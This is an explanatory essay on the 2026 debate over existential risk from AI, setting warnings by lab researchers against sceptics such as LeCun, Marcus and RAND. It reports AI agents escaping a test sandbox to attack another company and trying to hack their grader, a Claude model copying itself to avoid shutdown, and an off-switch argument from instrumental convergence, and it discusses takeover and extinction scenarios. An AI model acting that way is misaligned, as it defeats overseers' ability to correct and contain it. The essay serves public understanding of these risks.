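# Is fear of AI unfounded or a serious unsolved problem? How people argue about the risks of a technology that does not yet exist

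## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who are concerned about this risk think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that nobody yet knows how to prevent one. Sceptics think the warnings are unfounded, or far too uncertain to guide action. Both groups include some of the scientists who built the field. The systems that would pose the danger do not exist yet, so neither side can settle the matter by examining one. They argue instead from theory, the history of other technologies, experiments on weaker systems and personal judgements of probability, and much of the dispute is about how much weight such arguments deserve.

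### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before about 2030.

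Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

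Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, which was his own estimate and not the company's. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that he later said the risk from today's models remains low.

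On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, though not to stop training them. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His other reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each leading company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement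 with authoritarian governments. The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote "I agree with Dario", and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said "Dario is right" (Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

The White House disagreed. On 13 September David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the two companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The next day President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also reported that he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

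### Three questions in one argument

The participants that week were answering at least three questions: whether the danger is real, who gains from talk of it, and what anyone should do. Their arguments are easy to mistake for a single debate with two sides.

Hubinger and the AI researcher Gary Marcus were both talking about whether the danger is real. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, said he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans (his reply appears in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). The two contradict each other, and evidence or argument could in principle change either one's mind.

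In the post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and took no position on whether the unreleased models are dangerous. He mostly asked who profits. He argued that if the companies refuse to slow down on their own, their warnings were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by an industry to shape the rules in its own favour. He proposed voluntary restraint. Sacks and Amodei agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are free to slow down, but they disagree about whether the government should help, and on what terms.

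Trump's word "hoax" combines two of the questions: whether the fear is false and whether somebody is spreading it on purpose. He mainly offered arguments about people, which could help answer the second question, but showing that AI cannot destroy humanity would take an argument about machines.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A company can profit from a true warning. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which is some reason to think he is sincere but very little reason to think he is right about superintelligence. Believing in the danger does not determine which policy someone supports, either. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may still oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead, while someone who puts it at 1% may want a slowdown because they think even 1% is far too high.

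### Where the argument came from

Little of what Coxon wrote was new. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that condition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement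 calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems, signed it, as did Altman and Amodei. Hostile commentators call people who give such warnings "doomers".

### What the concerned are afraid of

Existential risk, as defined at the start, includes extinction and other outcomes from which humanity could never recover, such as permanent subjection to machines or to a tyrant who controls them. It excludes even terrible disasters if people could eventually put them right. Amodei's botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that alone would not make it an existential risk.

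The distinction matters whenever someone quotes a probability. Hubinger's 10% referred to the death of every human within a decade. Amodei's best-known figure, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeated that week, was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Two people can give the same percentage for "doom" and be forecasting different events, because some use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

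Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. It is difficult because developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They reward results that look good, and the system may learn to get the reward in a way nobody wanted. Amodei reported that the OpenAI agents in July tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. He distinguished alignment from capability, and thought a more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage even if it were no worse aligned.

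Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It is a convenient endpoint, but the worry about AI does not depend on anyone reaching it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that an AI need not match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous and "just needs to surpass enough of them". A sceptic who shows that some machine lacks common sense or cannot fold laundry has therefore not yet answered his argument.

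The harm itself could come about in several ways, and they call for different remedies:

- Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to carry out. A terrorist who gets a model's help in designing a pathogen is the standard example. Alignment with the user's wishes is no protection here, because the user's wishes are the problem.
- An accident is harm that nobody intended, from a system that its operators can still stop and repair.
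- Loss of control is the case in which a system pursues ends its operators do not want and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

The difference between an accident and loss of control is a matter of degree, and people classify the Hugging Face attack differently. OpenAI had not asked for it, which fits an accident. But the agents broke out of their test environment to do it, and a system would need that ability, among others, to escape control for good. The damage was small, and OpenAI was able to pause some of its tests afterwards. The extinction warnings rest mainly on loss of control and, to a lesser extent, on misuse involving biological weapons. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Marcus accepts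 the warnings about misuse but rejects those about extinction.

### Speculative and unfounded

A speculative technology is one whose abilities and effects people must argue about before anyone can observe them. AI is an awkward case because part of it already exists. Over a billion people use chatbots, but there is no superintelligence yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs, judged that the systems available at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hubinger said much the same about current models. He and the sceptics disagree about future ones.

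People in this debate often use "speculative" and "unfounded" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A speculative claim is one that nobody can yet check by observation, while an unfounded claim is one that nobody has good reason to believe. An engineer who warns that an unbuilt dam would leak because the rock beneath the site is porous is speculating, but has good reason for the warning. Someone who insists that a standing bridge will fall tomorrow, without ever having examined it, is making an unfounded claim, even though anyone could inspect the bridge.

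The researchers' warnings can't be validated yet, but they can be appraised, contrary to a note in which Axios told its readers they were "impossible to validate or appraise". A reader can ask what mechanism the warnings rely on, whether each step follows, whether weaker systems already show any of the predicted behaviour, and how well similar forecasts have done. A sceptic who wants to call the fear unfounded has to find fault with the reasons for it. It is not enough that nobody has seen a dangerous superintelligence, because nobody has seen a safe one either. People who are concerned also need a better argument than "You can't rule it out", which is true of many things that nobody should spend money on.

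### Probability and how evidence changes it

Hubinger's "10%" is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believes something. It means he thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. It cannot be a frequency, because although an airline can count its flights and crashes, there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence and how many of them died. Hinton, who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

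Guesses of this kind still have to obey rules. One is that a broad event cannot be less probable than a narrow event it contains, so anyone who gives extinction 10% must give "extinction or permanent loss of control" at least 10%. The other rule concerns new evidence. It is due to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9: one chance for, nine against. If H is a claim and E is a new observation, then

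$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The odds of a claim after an observation equal its odds before the observation multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a householder thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden leak. She turns off every tap at night and compares the water meter at bedtime and at breakfast. With a leak, the meter would move on 80% of nights. Without one, it would move on 10% of nights, for example because a cistern refills. If the meter has moved, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8, so her odds go from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. If it hasn't moved, the ratio is 20 divided by 90, and her 10% drops to about 2.4%. Failing to see something is therefore evidence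 that it isn't there, and that evidence is stronger the more likely she was to see it if it was.

Her plumber, who knows that houses of that age rarely leak, starts at 1%. He accepts her meter reading and the same ratio of 8, and arrives at about 7.5%. Neither has made a mistake. They agree on how strong the evidence is but still disagree about the leak because they started with different probabilities. Her brother says there is a leak in every house he visits, whether or not there is one, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

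The size of Coxon's audience is the same kind of evidence as the brother's. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with the audiences for earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about a million. Coxon posted after months of growing public anger about data centres had primed people to listen, and that can help a post spread whether its claim is true or false.

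Hubinger's reply deserves more weight, though how much depends on the claim. He would be unlikely to announce that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence if his own team had a good one, so the likelihood ratio on that point is high. On whether AI will kill everyone, the ratio is much closer to 1. People who fear that outcome are the most likely to take up alignment research, so a head of alignment science would probably be frightened whether or not the fear is justified. The Anthropic researchers who agreed with him work with the same models and talk to the same colleagues, so multiplying in a full ratio for each of them would count much of the same evidence repeatedly.

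## The case that the fear is unfounded

President Trump called the danger a hoax and saw nothing that needed fixing. Most of the scholars who reject the extinction warnings, by contrast, think AI already does a lot of harm. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told his readers two days after Coxon's posts that they need not worry about dying by 2030, but he also called the growing power of OpenAI and Anthropic highly dangerous. The science writer Philip Ball, in an essay for Prospect (2026), listed harms he considers real and present: floods of machine-made junk content, theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs, and an industry that cares less and less about privacy or democracy. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that forecasts of extinction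 are guesses. She also compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's lives.

Yann LeCun is closer to Trump's end of the range. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The summer's rogue-agent incidents don't trouble him either, because he thinks better design would have prevented all of them. Evidence that AI is costing people their jobs or filling the internet with fakes counts against someone who sees no problem, but not against Marcus or Ball, who had already made those points.

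### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. He found the book's account of how people would be killed weak and unconvincing.

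Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single good scenario would refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scenario had to end in the death of the whole species, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

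The team examined three ways an AI might try to kill everyone and found nuclear war the least likely to succeed. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate near 100%, and that an AI could spread it quickly worldwide. The remaining obstacle was that the AI would have to separately hunt down communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The team wrote of this route that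 "we cannot rule out the possibility", in a report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not see what an AI would contribute to it.

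On every route, an AI would need four things at once: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer concluded that extinction could not happen by accident and would be immensely difficult to bring about. He also wrote that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and that "it is not absurd to say" that AI could kill us all.

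The study is much less reassuring than its reputation suggests. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites it as reassurance and adds that its authors thought extinction probably should be ruled out, but the published finding is that it can't be. In the same column, Vermeer says that extinction forecasts look like quantitative predictions by experts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on "critical untestable assumptions about how events will unfold". That is a fair criticism of anyone who gives a date and a percentage, but it is less fair to the underlying worry. Nobody can test a whole story about extinction, but people can measure the four requirements in Vermeer's own study. For example, they can test whether an AI system persuades employees to hide its actions, and they can track how much of a power station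 or a chip factory still needs human workers.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied a month after the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It first objected that RAND had examined only three methods, and that a system much cleverer than the researchers might choose another. That is true of any list, however long, so it cannot raise anyone's estimate of the risk by much. Its second objection, that conquerors seldom kill everybody, is stronger. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the whole country surrendered. An AI that had taken control of humanity in this way could then kill people off slowly, by any means, or keep them in subjection, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Taking control would be much easier than killing everyone directly,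 which was the test RAND used.

But it isn't as low as the Rotterdam figure implies. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI with no soldiers would have to get people or robots to occupy a country for it, so RAND's requirements about physical systems and persuasion still apply, in a milder form.

### Machines that never had to survive

RAND assumed that the AI had a hostile objective, and LeCun thinks that assumption makes no sense. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people fear AI because they picture it as an animal. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because ancestors without those drives left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such ancestry. On this view, intelligence is a tool that can serve any purpose, and the desire to rule is a separate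 trait that evolved in some social species. LeCun often adds that the smartest humans are rarely in charge, and that orangutans, which are smart and solitary, show little interest in dominating others. Leaders routinely manage staff who are smarter than they are. He wrote in a post reproduced in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, makes a related contrast between real AIs and the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it.

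The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun with a toy example of a robot that has no instincts. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it fetches the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. A person nearby will switch it off on the way with some probability *p*, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Staying switched on helps the robot get the coffee even though it doesn't fear death or want power, and Bostrom argued that it would help with almost any goal. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence.

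LeCun replied that only an extraordinarily stupid engineer would build such a robot. A sensible one would put safeguards into the objective and add more whenever something unforeseen went wrong. In the toy example, the engineer adds a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot then presses it only if *p* is greater than *c*, so a penalty of 1 or more stops it. But if the robot can also lock the person in the kitchen, and nobody thought to penalize locking doors, it will do that instead. The engineer can then add a penalty for locking doors. LeCun is right that engineering normally proceeds this way, and it works as long as engineers notice every omission while they can still correct it. People worried about AI expect that sooner or later they will notice one too late. Drives are also difficult to "hardwire", because developers train today's systems and can only check afterwards, imperfectly,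 which drives they got.

Hinton applies Russell's point to real systems. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had been telling audiences about a test in which a Claude model appeared to try to save itself by copying itself to another server. But the testers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and had explained how it could copy itself. Like Russell's coffee robot, the model had been given a single overriding goal. The test is some evidence that a system will protect itself when it has such a goal, but very little evidence that it would do so without one.

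AI might also acquire drives through evolution, the route LeCun rules out. If companies keep the AI systems that spread and discard the rest, something like natural selection could favour selfish ones. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, argues that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines, because people plan and do the selecting, much as farmers did when they domesticated animals. It concedes, however, that superintelligent AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger. LeCun's argument from evolution therefore holds as long as humans do the selecting.

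### Gaps in the theory

Russell's robot behaves as it does because it perfectly maximises a badly chosen reward. Several researchers have tried to prove something more general. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible reward functions keeps a wide range of options open. That includes avoiding shutdown, since an agent that has been switched off has no options left.

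The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that theorems like this one fall well short of what the case for catastrophe needs. "Most possible reward functions" means most of the functions that anyone could write down. Developers don't draw goals at random from that collection, so a majority within it is weak evidence about the goals that training will produce. Keeping options open is also a long way from disempowering humanity.

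These objections substantially weaken the theorems but do less to weaken the worry. The worry depends only on some goals, not necessarily most, being dangerous and on somebody training a capable system towards one of them by mistake. Whether that is likely depends on training methods, so a theorem about all possible goals can't settle it either way.

Thorstad also disputes I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, now often called the singularity. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he interprets this as the claim that progress will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this requires implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Economists have calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as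 many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest stage of a process also limits its overall speed, so automating most of AI research might not make the whole much faster. Physics also limits how much computing anyone can do with a given supply of energy and material.

Even if each machine builds a better one, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If the first generation of AI researchers makes its successor 50% more capable, the second manages a further 25%, the third 12.5%, and the gain keeps halving, capability grows forever but never reaches 2.4 times the starting point. If every generation managed 50%, ten generations would multiply capability by almost 58. Good's argument establishes that there will be a sequence of improvements but not which kind, and Thorstad is right that its defenders have often assumed the explosive kind.

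The history of chips can also support the other side. Industry did find 18 times as many researchers, but it took about half a century, because researchers have to be born and educated. A company that wants 18 times as many AI researchers can copy them, if it has the computers to run them on, so its workforce may grow faster than the problems get harder. Amodei's statement that AI's help was already the main cause of faster progress in 2026 is evidence that the sequence hasn't fizzled yet, although it doesn't show that the sequence will continue through several orders of magnitude. AI may be dangerous even if the sequence stops before then. Pachocki pointed out that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, and that a machine twice as good as the best human hackers could do terrible things without any singularity.

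LeCun objects to the same step in a different way. In Seoul in October, according to Park Ji-eun's report for the Korean site iNews24 (2026), he said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports a lecture in Paris a month earlier, in which he told students that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, because they learn to predict sequences of words without modelling the physical world. He may turn out to be right about physical tasks such as kitchen work. But in Seoul he allowed that mathematics and software development were exceptions to his claim that today's AI merely replays human knowledge. AI research and hacking are both largely mathematics and software, so a system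 with uneven abilities could still be worrying if those were its strengths.

### Whether a good argument counts as evidence

A reader who finds no decisive flaw in the warnings may still feel no obligation to believe them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended that reaction in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He described being completely convinced by a crank's revised history of the ancient world, then by a rebuttal so good that he felt foolish for having doubted the standard account, and then by the crank's reply. He concluded that a skilled arguer could persuade him of anything in a subject he didn't know. If a false argument would convince him as easily as a true one, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the view he started with, usually the expert consensus.

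This is good advice, and it explains why it can be rational to remain unpersuaded by an argument that one can't refute. But it gives only limited support to scepticism about AI. It works best when experts agree and one can defer to them, and on AI they disagree. Two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning are among the most prominent people giving the warning, and the third thinks it absurd. The advice also applies to reassuring arguments, including LeCun's story about evolution, which is itself a clever chain of reasoning on an unfamiliar subject. Alexander himself kept his rule for notoriously deceptive topics that he knew little about. He didn't apply it to AI, and helped to write *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario that includes an ending in which AI wipes out humanity.

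Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases and, after removing duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject, read the remaining 81. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and frequent descriptions of AI as though it were a person. Some papers defined dangerous AI as conscious AI, and one included the prediction that machines would develop motives once they became aware of their own mortality. Almost none discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that a future with such AI would depend on.

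The complaint about the papers is justified, but it applies only partly to the central argument, because much of the influential writing on the subject appeared in books, reports and blogs, which the search deliberately excluded. Russell's robot is not conscious and does not know that it will die, so removing every sentence about sentient machines from the literature would not change his argument.

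In the most demanding version of the complaint, sceptics set a standard of evidence for those who fear AI to meet. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* takes its model from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it and found that it could not. The first test went ahead three years later. The essay calls for the same discipline about AI, rather than panic or campaigning. It's a good example, but an odd one for a sceptic to choose, because Bethe's colleagues had a theory that could answer their question, and nobody has one for superintelligence. They also did the calculation before the explosion, and it had to show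 that the test was safe. Hubinger complains that the people building superintelligence can't yet show that it is safe.

### Human error and the off switch

Newspaper critics of the extinction warnings tend to rely on simpler arguments than these and seldom set them out in full. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three common objections as numbered premises and conclusions so that readers could see which step each argument most depends on.

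The argument from human frailty holds that the real danger is people. In outline it goes like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed, ignorance or malice.
2. So reducing those failings reduces the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

Premise 3 is plainly true, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute premises 1 and 4. Against premise 1, they argue that research groups working separately and responsibly might each produce something harmless that becomes dangerous when somebody combines the pieces. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination was itself a human failing, but by that standard every technological disaster in history is due to human frailty, and premise 1 is uninformative. Premise 4 fails because somebody has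 to study how a takeover might happen to know which failings matter most, and the argument concludes that this work is unnecessary.

People made this argument often in autumn 2026. LeCun said the agents that attacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote that talk of rogue agents escaping from cages and scheming together is a misleading metaphor, and that the blame lies with the humans who failed to build safe testing conditions. She and LeCun are right about who is to blame, but agents can be dangerous even when humans are at fault. If OpenAI, one of the richest and most expert companies in the field, could not build a secure sandbox for its agents in July 2026, that is a reason to worry about whether sandboxes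 will contain later ones. LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is also hard to accept, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack.

The second argument is that humanity will pass many checkpoints before disaster and can stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues added that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would be no more likely to destroy us than we are to destroy the plants that make our oxygen. It could manage without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, though from people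 misusing AI.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They give up on the later ones almost entirely, because a superintelligence, which by definition exceeds humans at planning, persuasion and hacking, would foresee the off switch, copy itself, and earn or steal what it needed. This argument is too quick, because being better than people at every mental task doesn't give a machine a repair crew. Richards describes this dependence on people, and RAND identified the same obstacle when it listed the ability to operate without human maintainers. A sounder criticism of relying on this obstacle is that it shrinks as people automate more of the economy, which they are doing for their own reasons.

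They are more convincing on the earlier checkpoints. Stopping in time requires people to recognise that the next system is the dangerous one, and then to agree not to build it. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and developers still understand little of how the models work inside. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, no leading company joined. By September 2026 the heads of several were asking for a slower pace, so agreement may be easier to reach than it looked, but they were asking because none of them wanted to stop alone. Pinker's "don't build one" is good advice, but it is hard to find anyone who can act on it.

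### Whether the warnings distract from present harm

Ball and many scholars who study AI's effects on society care most about the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. The second is that if it does all this, it draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

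They find the first step mostly unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm, so the alarm need not have brought in the money. Executives have always had too much influence over policy on their own products, and in tobacco and energy they used it to play down the risks. On legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models in the same month that he signed several on deepfakes. The second step assumes that attention is a fixed quantity, but someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI may well start to worry about others.

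Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the assumption that fear of an AI catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All of them then rated how much different risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every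 group, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiment comes close to refuting the claim that ordinary people can't hold both worries at once, because its sample was large and it gave the distraction effect a fair chance to appear. But its participants read headlines on a screen and answered a questionnaire immediately afterwards, so it can't show how a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon, or a foundation choosing between two grants, would divide its attention. Ball is concerned with settings like these, where attention really is limited. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as arguing that regulations built around "a future fantasy" overlook where power lies now. Ball and the linguist Emily Bender also complain that journalists treat people inside the industry as authorities, whether they are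 boasting or warning, and consult everybody else only as token sceptics. Surveys of public worry can't test that complaint. A better test of the political version of the distraction claim would be to count the bills on privacy, copyright or automated hiring that moved or stalled after September 2026, when the extinction warnings filled the news.

Marcus goes beyond the distraction argument and claims that a decade of warnings about doom has made the frontier companies richer and stronger, because investors put in billions more every time somebody says AI will kill us all. The evidence on ChatGPT and investment also weakens this claim, at least as a general explanation of the money. His other criticism is harder to dismiss. He estimates that the people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, and says that none of the safety work they have funded has produced a demonstrated,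 working solution to the central problem. Hubinger, who leads some of that work, says much the same.

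## The case that AI is a normal technology

Marcus and Hubinger agree at least that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a tool and that people can and should stay in control of it. They think this will take neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough.

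The word "normal" misleads people. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so they object when people call them sceptics. In 2026 Narayanan told the political writer Yascha Mounk that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people study them. But he expects any large effect of AI, good or bad, to take decades, because he sees many obstacles between building a more capable model and changing the world with it. That would leave time for ordinary remedies such as regulation and retraining.

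### From a better model to a changed economy

Their account of how technology spreads comes from historians and economists who studied earlier inventions. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Diffusion is the process in which people and organisations take up the products and rearrange their work around them. In a World Bank presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and names something that slows each stage. For software it looks roughly like this:

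| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Every team has software made for it alone | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

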